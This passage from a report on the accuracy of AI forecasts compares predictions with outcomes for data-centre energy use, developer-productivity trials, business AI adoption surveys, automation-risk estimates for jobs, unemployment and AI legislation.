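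Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, attributed the shortfall mostly to companies installing fewer servers than expected because of the 2008 recession and virtualisation, which lets one machine do the work of several.

Efficiency mattered more after 2010. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* that computing in the world's data centres rose by 550% from 2010 to 2018, while their electricity use rose by 6%. Electricity per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year because chips improved, servers sat idle less often, and companies moved work from small server rooms to large cloud facilities that waste less power on cooling. A forecast that was exactly right about the growth in computing but assumed constant efficiency would have overestimated electricity use sixfold. Andrae and Edler (2015)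 published a worst case in which communication technology, including data centres, would use 51% of the world's electricity by 2030. The International Energy Agency now expects data centres to use just under 3% then, although its figure leaves out networks and personal devices.

The flat trend ended soon after the Berkeley researchers projected in 2016 that American data centers would use another 4% more electricity by 2020, reaching 73 billion kWh. Their 2024 report revised the earlier estimates, putting use at 58 billion kWh in 2014, 76 billion in 2018 and 176 billion in 2023. The growth they had forecast for 2020 was therefore at most about 15% of the actual growth, after two decades in which overestimating had been the bigger risk. The large efficiency gains were mostly one-off, and AI chips draw far more power than ordinary servers.

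None of the main recent projections has reached its target year. The 2024 report projects that American data centres will use 325 to 580 billion kWh in 2028, so its high figure is 1.8 times its low one. In early 2024, the International Energy Agency said that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies could use more than 1,000 billion kWh worldwide in 2026. A year later it forecast about 945 billion for data centres alone, in 2030. Some of the difference comes from leaving out cryptocurrencies, but most of it comes from expecting a slower rise. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which confirms that demand is large. For comparison, American data centres of all kinds averaged about 20 gigawatts in 2023.

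### Inputs that companies choose

Executives' guesses about future demand influence electricity use, chip purchases and capital spending. In one set of Epoch AI estimates, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 4.6-fold a year and spending on them grew 2.6-fold. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for more than three-fifths of the growth in computing power, and better hardware for most of the rest.

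Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending grew threefold a year. In 2023, anyone forecasting Anthropic's later spending would have had to foresee the demand for its products, which is the same problem as forecasting its revenue.

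Analysts' forecasts of capital spending were among the least accurate for any input, so the record of technical forecasts improves if spending counts as a societal outcome. Algorithmic progress would still count as technical, because no executive sets its rate and it doesn't depend on customers adopting anything. Yet it was the input that Cotra's model got most wrong.

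## Experiments whose results were forecast in advance

Revenue, capital spending and employment depend on many things besides AI, so scoring a forecast of AI's effect on them requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI. In an experiment, researchers can make that comparison by choosing at random which people or tasks get access to AI. The two groups then differ on average only in that access, so the gap between their results is AI's effect plus some chance variation. If the researchers collect forecasts before anyone knows the result, they can score the forecasts directly against it.

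These forecasts concern what people achieve with AI rather than what AI can do alone, so they count as forecasts of AI's effects on society. But the questions are very narrow, and each is answered by one published number within months. If narrowness were enough to make forecasts accurate, these should be accurate.

### Software developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, conducted for METR. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. The 246 tasks took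 two hours on average. When allowed AI, the programmers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result. They described the design, the projects and the programmers' experience with AI, and offered most of the experts up to $50 for accuracy. Every group expected AI to save time:

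| Group | Change in time per task | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI | Error compared with assuming no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes | 2.6 times as large |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes | 3.7 times as large |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes | 3.8 times as large |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes | |

The last column compares errors on a logarithmic scale. A forecast that AI would make no difference would have been much more accurate than those of all three groups.

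The study had only 16 developers, so the measured effect is uncertain, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Even at +2%, every group would have been wrong about the direction. The size also depends on an adjustment for task difficulty. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on a simple average, but they happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' advance estimates. Correcting for this gives 19%.

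The developers were quite good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between their estimates and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and even after using it in the experiment, they still mistakenly believed that it had saved them 20% of their time.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and complex, and the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The tools were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The fifth explanation is that the developers' optimism about AI contributed to the slowdown. They were free to work without AI, so they could have avoided much of the delay if they had known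 it would slow them down.

METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

### METR's later measurements

The tools in that trial are now long out of date, and the 19% slowdown doesn't describe the present. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that the second trial's data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

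METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial missed the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the estimates are probably too low and are only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up.

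This problem may have existed to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in that trial described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

If the 18% figure is about right, the developers' original forecast of a 24% saving was inaccurate for the trial but roughly right for the tools they had within a year. Many of the missed predictions in the State of AI Report were also too early.

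METR has since tried designs in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 model or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measured the gain from a newer model over an older one, which is a different quantity from the one the economists and machine-learning experts forecast in 2025.

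Other evidence has no control group. METR (2026) used records of work with coding agents to estimate that seven of its staff finished AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, and treated these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In November 2026 it also published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. No comparable group of Anthropic researchers was working without AI, so METR had to judge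 what the pace would have been without it.

Self-reported gains from AI remain hard to check. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026, and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. In March 2025 the first trial was under way, and its developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but its respondents may also have overestimated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains of any group.

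METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they then report. This would test whether people are consistent, but it would not reveal an error they make every year. For example, the forecasts of someone who overstates AI's value by half in both surveys would appear accurate.

### Language models and novices in biology

A second trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, tested whether language models available in mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory biology. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology to forecast them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports these forecasts, which were collected on behalf of the Forecasting Research Institute.

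The median forecaster expected 27% of novices to succeed with language models and 12% without them. In the trial, about 5% succeeded with the models and 7% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%, but they still expected the models to double the success rate.

Part of the error had nothing to do with AI, because the forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without it. Researchers can remove this part by telling forecasters the control group's result. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) did so when it asked experts and laypeople to forecast 20 experiments on cooperation. Each forecaster saw how a group had performed when its members could not punish one another, and predicted only how it would perform when they could.

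After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result, the median forecast of success with language models was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The forecasters had moved almost all the way to the measured figure. That would be sensible if the success rate were stable, but AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and forecasters who treat one old measurement as the current value could now make the opposite mistake and forecast too low a rate.

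### Economic and behavioural experiments

The two AI trials are too few to show how accurate such forecasts usually are. Researchers have collected far more forecasts of experiments in economics and psychology. In four projects, hundreds of experts predicted whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled the data, and *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) summarises the results. The experts were right between 58% and 86% of the time, averaging 66% in surveys and 73% in prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. They did better than chance, but they already knew what the original experiments had found.

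Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested AI systems on a harder task, forecasting the size of effects that nobody had yet published. Vivalt gave six language models the detailed plans that economists often register before running an experiment, then compared the models' forecasts with results that came out after each model's training data ended. The models had no internet access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them on randomised experiments.

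Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies between people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, could be tested only on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points.

Vivalt compared Astra with two baselines, one that always predicts zero (the no-change baseline for an experiment) and one that predicts the average effect in the other papers. The mean squared error was 0.021 for Astra, 0.035 for the average of the other papers and 0.040 for zero, so Astra's skill was 0.39 against the average and 0.47 against zero. Where Vivalt could calculate it, about two-fifths of Astra's squared error came from chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could have avoided.

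The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Each gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and for the oldest, GPT-5.1, 65%. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. The models also tended to slightly exaggerate the size of effects. When Astra forecast an effect one unit larger, the reported effect was on average only 0.86 units larger.

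Vivalt's sample probably makes the models look more accurate than they are. She started with 14,103 questions from 39 papers and could match only a fraction of them to published results. Studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast, and the models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions. Some results may also have leaked into the training data, although the models still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers they had forecast best. She did not ask people the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether the models beat human experts.

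### What forecasters of the AI trials lacked

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in both AI trials, but underestimated its benchmark performance in the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel. People can underestimate how quickly models will improve at tests and still overestimate how much a given model helps someone do a job.

The experts had earlier measurements of AI's effect on programming, but from a different kind of work. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments on artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, which found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. The midpoint is 38.5%, almost exactly what both groups of experts forecast. This may be a coincidence, but it would also fit if the experts had relied on those results and not adjusted enough for experienced people working on large projects they knew well.

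The developers knew how people use the tools, but their forecasts were still wrong. They lacked a record of how long their own work took with and without AI. There was also no trend to extend, because hardly anyone had run the same experiment twice and the tools changed between experiments.

Vivalt's models received descriptions as detailed as those the experts received, but they had a much better starting point, because most effects in economic experiments are small and a forecast close to zero is rarely far off. The effects of AI tools have no such settled range. The forecasts of the AI trials were less accurate than assuming no effect, even though they covered narrow questions over short horizons. Vivalt's results suggest that societal questions can be forecast well when there are many similar cases to draw on.

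### From a trial to an economy

Even when a trial's result is forecast accurately, a large gap remains between that result and AI's effect on the economy, partly because people change what they work on. METR (2026) distinguishes between the time AI saves on the tasks people did before, the time it saves on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work, which lies between the first two.

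Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week writing and 10 hours programming, and AI makes programming five times as fast but does nothing for writing. The same work would now take 32 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.25 times. The researcher then switches to 20 hours of each. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 120 hours, including 100 of programming, so the speedup is 3 times. The true gain in value is between 1.25 and 3 times, because much of the extra programming was not worth doing before. The speedup a trial measures therefore depends on which tasks its participants bring.

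Becker and colleagues noted that their result was consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code, so even a perfectly measured effect for 16 experts would be weak evidence of the effect for the average programmer.

A trial also changes the work of a few people while everyone around them works as usual. When AI speeds up a whole industry, later stages of the work can limit the gain, as with the software releases that Eastwood described. Firms that gain from AI may also take business from rivals, which adds nothing to total output. And a trial in which people finish a job sooner can't show whether their employer will give them more work or employ fewer of them.

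## Forecasts of adoption, jobs and laws

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has included AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks it contacts about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they think they will use it in the next six months. The share who expect to use AI can be compared with the share who report using it in the same survey six months later. About 16% of the businesses respond, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), and the Bureau weights their answers to represent employers nationally.

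### What firms expected and what they did

In autumn 2023, 3.8% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services and 6.5% planned to within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). Bonney and colleagues put use at 5.4% in late February 2024 and expected it to reach 6.6% by early autumn. Both forecasts were too high, as use in the third quarter of 2024 was 5.9%, according to Goldman Sachs data in PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs*.

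Firms' next forecast was much more accurate. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reported that 6.3% of firms used AI at the end of 2024 and 9.2% expected to. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that use at the end of June 2025 was in line with those expectations.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question from using AI "in producing goods or services" to using it "in any of its business functions". Between then and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. Later figures averaged 21% from mid-May to late July, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

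| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected within six months | Later figure | Share of the change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 5.9% (third quarter of 2024) | At least 1.2 |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.9% (third quarter of 2024) | 2.3 |
| End of 2024 | 6.3% | 9.2% | About 9% (June 2025) | About 1 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | 21% (May to July 2026) | 1.3 |
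| Spring 2026 | 19.8% | At most 23% | 24.6% (early October 2026) | At most 0.7 |

The shares are in log-odds. The autumn 2023 forecast was for spring 2024, so the table compares it with a figure from a few months later, and the true share was probably above 1.2. The spring 2026 figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which reports expected use of 20% to 23% over the preceding six months.

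Only the forecast from February 2024 was less accurate than assuming no change. The forecast from the end of 2024 was also more accurate than extending the trend. Use had risen from 4.6% to 6.3% during 2024, and another half-year of the same proportional growth would have taken it to 7.4%, well below the actual figure of about 9%. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, shifted the forecasts forward by six months to compare them with actual use. Expected use began to climb in August 2024, and actual use stayed on its old path until it sped up about six months later. The firms had foreseen an acceleration that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from past use.

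The firms did not foresee how much AI use would rise next. Use rose slowly from December 2025 to April 2026, and if that trend had continued, it would have reached about 22.8% by early October, almost the same as the highest figure the firms expected. It actually reached 24.6%.

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels compared firms' expected and actual adoption of AI across industries. They described a learning curve in which adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. The bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that firms' forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries.

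An average error of 2 points is large compared with the changes in national use, which rose by only half a point between February and the third quarter of 2024 and by about three points in the first half of 2025. A forecast of no change would often have come as close. Some of the differences between industries may also be noise, since Goldschlag puts the standard error of a single sector's figure at 1 to 3 points. Even so, TechInformed reports that finance and professional services, which use AI heavily, underestimated how much their use would grow between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

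### The forecast that a new question spoiled

The table omits firms' forecast of their own AI use. In September 2025, about 10% of firms used AI and about 14% expected to within six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). By March 2026, the Census Bureau was asking the broader question, and 19.1% said yes. Taken at face value, firms had underestimated their use of AI by five points, but the change in question may explain some of the gap.

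The firms had probably overestimated how much their use of AI would grow. Measured use was 10% in September with the old question and 17.3% in November with the new one. If the change of wording explains the whole jump, it multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.88 (from 0.111 to 0.209). Dividing the odds for March 2026 by 1.88 gives 11.1% on the old question. Some of the jump was surely real growth, though. If use had kept rising at the previous year's pace between September and November, the March figure would be 11.9%. On either estimate, the firms' forecast of 14% was two or three points too high, so they expected at least twice the growth that occurred.

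The conversion is rough because it assumes the wording had the same effect in March as in November. If it is about right, firms' forecasting did not improve as smoothly as a learning curve suggests.

The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have made little difference to reported use, which went from 24.6% to 24.2%, then to 25.0%. Reported use had changed by more than that between two surveys in early 2026, when the wording stayed the same.

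### Why these forecasts did fairly well

The firms in the survey were forecasting their own decisions, only six months ahead. A manager who has already signed a contract for an AI service has information that outside forecasters lack. The survey's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a panel of experts could predict adoption three or five years away. The LEAP experts' one-year forecast of AI-assisted working hours was much harder to judge, because the starting figure was in doubt.

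Reading the answers as forecasts also has two flaws. The first is that the question covers any use in the next six months, while the result covers a particular two weeks. A firm that uses AI once a quarter could answer both questions truthfully and still appear to have forecast wrongly. This pushes expected use above actual use even when every firm is right.

The other flaw biases forecasts in the opposite direction. Firms can answer only yes, no or "do not know", so their answers don't record small probabilities. If 100 firms that don't use AI each have a 10% chance of starting within six months, all of them should answer no, but about ten will start. The combined forecast is that none will adopt AI, even though each firm judged its own chances correctly. If unplanned adoption is becoming more common, as AI is added to software that firms already own, forecasts like the one from spring 2026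 will tend to be too low.

Longer forecasts from the same survey have been less accurate. In *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024), the U.S. Census Bureau fitted straight lines to a year of data ending in August 2024. It calculated that, if the trends persisted, firms with at least 250 employees would take another six years to reach 25% use, and firms with one to four employees about 15 years. Willison's chart shows that in October 2026 use was 40.7% among the larger firms and 23.3% among the smaller ones.

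Most of that apparent failure comes from the change in the question's wording. Large firms' use was about 12% in September 2025 under the old wording and about 30% by February 2026 under the new one. Converting the October 2026 figure as before gives about 18%. The straight line predicted 14%, so it was too low by about four percentage points rather than more than twenty. A straight line was also unlikely to fit well, because adoption of a new technology usually speeds up before it slows down.

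Some readers of the same data have erred in the other direction. Use among large firms fell from just under 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025, and ITPro reported that Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw the start of a slowdown. Finance professor Arpit Gupta commented that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered". Large firms' use, as measured by the broader survey question, then rose by about ten points in eight months. In June, before the dip, analysts at the bank UBS had said that overall adoption would soon pass 10%, and it reached 10% in September.

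### Which adoption figure a forecast means

Estimates of adoption at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, depending on the survey. Allen compared three:

| What the survey measured | Late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | 18% |
| Share of workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Share of workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Share of workers whose firm uses AI of any kind | 78% |

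Much of the gap depends on whether adoption is measured as a share of firms or of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of those firms' workers. If all of these large firms used AI and no others did, adoption would be 0.9% by firms and 56% by workers. Allen also suspects that senior executives, who answered the survey behind the two highest figures, feel some pressure to report that they use AI.

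The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* describes a similar problem in comparisons between countries. The European Union's survey lists eight technologies, while the American one has a single general question, which probably misses some of the use that Europeans report. A forecast that "40% of businesses will use AI by 2027" could therefore be right by one official survey and badly wrong by another. AI benchmarks can change too, as OSWorld did in 2025, but rarely by a factor of four.

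### The 47% of jobs at risk

The most quoted forecast about AI and work predates all these surveys. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne asked a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels. Its inputs were nine official ratings of how much each occupation depends on things that were hard for computers, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable, and called any probability above 70% high risk. The 47% is the share of workers in those high-risk occupations, not a forecast of the share of jobs that would disappear.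 Even as a forecast of what machines could do, it implies only that at least a third of all jobs would become automatable in the high-risk occupations (0.7 × 47% ≈ 33%), plus some in the lower-risk ones.

Frey and Osborne said they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. Many people read their figure as an unemployment forecast anyway, and as one it has done very badly. Unemployment was 7.2% when they published, and American employers have added more than 20 million jobs since.

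As a technical forecast, it can't be graded by counting jobs, but the ranking of occupations can be checked against what AI has learned to do. Frey and Osborne gave these probabilities:

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% |
| Drivers of heavy trucks | 79% |
| Graphic designers | 8% |
| Mathematicians | 5% |
| Developers of software applications | 4% |
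| Writers and authors | 4% |

The forecast has held up worst for the occupations at the bottom of the table. AI now proves famous theorems and writes most of the code at some companies, while most heavy trucks still have drivers. Goldman Sachs sees AI weighing on jobs in graphic design, marketing and parts of the technology industry, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Frey and Osborne had assumed that creative work would be among the last things computers learned. Their low probabilities may still turn out right for whole occupations, because AI can do much of the work in them without being able to do all of it. But the ranking was a poor guide to which workers would feel the effects first. The forecast is a counterexample to the idea that forecasters get the technology right and its effects on society wrong.

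The estimated share of jobs at risk also depended on the method. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They used data on what individual workers did instead of treating everyone in an occupation as alike. Many people in "automatable" occupations spend part of the day on tasks machines could not do, such as dealing with customers face to face.

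### Radiologists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Ten years after Hinton's 2016 advice, radiologists are in short supply. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (*Works in Progress*, 2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025. Vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiology was one of the best-paid careers in medicine, with average pay 48% higher than in 2015.

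Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, presents his admission as a reason to doubt gloomy predictions about AI and jobs in general. One occupation is weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly when critics chose it because the prediction failed.

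His remark joined a technical claim about reading scans to a societal claim about how many radiologists hospitals would need. The second does not follow from the first. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work without supervision, hospitals could handle the same number of patients with 64% as many radiologists. But if cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order 56% more of them, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). In practice, AI has taken over much less of the work, because laws, insurers and hospitals generally require a doctor to sign off on each scan.

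Hinton may have been nearly right about what the technology could do with some kinds of image, but that would not have helped him forecast the number of radiologists. He also didn't need to guess at the size of the gap between the technology's abilities and its effect on jobs, because in 2016 anyone could have studied how radiologists spend their time.

### Unemployment and AI's effect on it

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The rate is near the bottom of CBO's range for the year, 3.9% to 5.4%. Forecasters who expected no upheaval in the labour market by now were right, as Todd pointed out, but so was anyone who simply expected unemployment to stay about the same.

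Forecasting AI's contribution to unemployment is a different task, and the available measurements differ on whether AI has raised or lowered it. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss each month. If all 208,000 were still out of work, they would add 0.12 percentage point to the unemployment rate. Goldman also estimated that construction tied to data centres was employing 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied. Furman estimates that the boom in data centres and share prices has lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage point.

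None of these figures cleanly measures AI's effect. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than blaming falling sales. They may also cut jobs because of AI without saying so, or hire fewer people, which doesn't show up as a layoff.

The Census Bureau has asked firms directly how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compared the answers from two rounds, two years apart:

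| Effect on the firm's employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Use of AI grew a great deal between the two survey rounds, yet the share of firms reporting any effect on jobs fell slightly. This is good evidence against large effects inside firms so far, but weaker evidence about the whole economy. A firm that lost business to a rival with better AI might not attribute its job cuts to AI, and a firm that closed would not answer at all. The answers also don't show how large each change was. Tabarrok found signs that AI was replacing more work where it replaced any. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks from employees (about a tenth of firms using AI), the share saying it had taken over a large number rose from 2.4% to 7.1%.

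Employers expect AI to have larger effects over the next few years than it has had so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

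It may never be clear whether the executives or the employees were right. If the 0.7% cut that executives predicted applied to all of the roughly 160 million working Americans, it would come to 1.1 million jobs, or about 31,000 a month for three years. The margin of error on the government's monthly payroll figure is more than 100,000, so the official totals might not show either that cut or the increase that employees predicted.

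Bolder forecasts are easier to check. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The early part of that period has passed with no sign of this, but the forecast runs until 2030. An unemployment rate of 15% would be obvious, even if people disagreed about its cause.

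Growth raises the same problem of attribution. Many economists expected AI to add little to output by 2026, and on productivity they look right so far, since Furman calls the signs of gains "debatable and not large". But he thinks the AI boom has added 0.6% to output, about half of it from building data centres and the rest from rising share prices. A forecast that AI would add 0.5% by making workers more productive would therefore have come close to his estimate, even though he attributes the growth to other causes.

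Economists seem to find AI's effects on society harder to forecast than its technical progress. Karger and colleagues found that more of the disagreement among their experts came from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different views about how fast AI would improve. Settling the technical questions would therefore leave most of the dispute in place. Disagreement does not directly measure accuracy, but when two forecasts conflict, at most one can be right.

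### Laws

Timing matters more for forecasts of legislation than for most other forecasts. Few new bills become law, so correctly predicting that many of them will fail shows almost no skill, but the odds change as a bill advances.

California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the largest AI models, shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on when the forecast is made. A forecaster who gave the bill a 2% chance of becoming law when a state senator introduced it in February 2024, because most bills fail, would have a Brier score of 0.0004 (lower is better). By September the legislature had passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signs more than four-fifths of the bills that reach him. A forecaster who then used that rate to say 80% would have a score of 0.64, because Newsom vetoed it. Both forecasters ignored everything specific to the bill, such as the lobbying by AI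 companies and the governor's doubts, so the gap between their scores doesn't reflect a difference in skill.

Forecasts about different bills are comparable only if they were made equally far from the outcome, such as 90 days before the deadline. Even then, a lot can change late in the process. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Forecasting the outcome that morning took very different abilities from forecasting it a month earlier.

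The wording of a forecasting question matters as much for laws as it does for adoption. In the same month that the House passed its budget bill, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Whether Congress "passed an AI law" in 2025 depends on whether this act counts as one.

The European Union's AI Act looks easier to forecast because its timetable is part of the law. It took effect in August 2024, and its bans on some uses and its rules for general-purpose models began on schedule, six months and a year later. The European Commission's powers to inspect such models and fine their developers also began on time, in August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But in November 2025 the Commission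 proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which companies found most burdensome, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027.

Executive orders give forecasters less evidence to work with than bills do, because they don't need a vote in Congress. An executive order in September 2026 renamed artificial intelligence, which changed the Census Bureau's question.

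## Accuracy records from outside AI

Most studies of AI forecasts score a few dozen questions over a few years. Researchers have scored thousands of forecasts about other technologies and about society in general. These larger records are a better test of whether technical forecasts are usually more accurate than societal ones, although AI's trends are faster than most and have a shorter history.

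### Technology costs as a random walk

Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The costs of many other technologies have fallen by a fairly steady percentage each year, though usually more slowly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well extending recent trends would have predicted the costs of 53 products, from memory chips to Japanese beer.

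They treated cost as a *random walk with drift*:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

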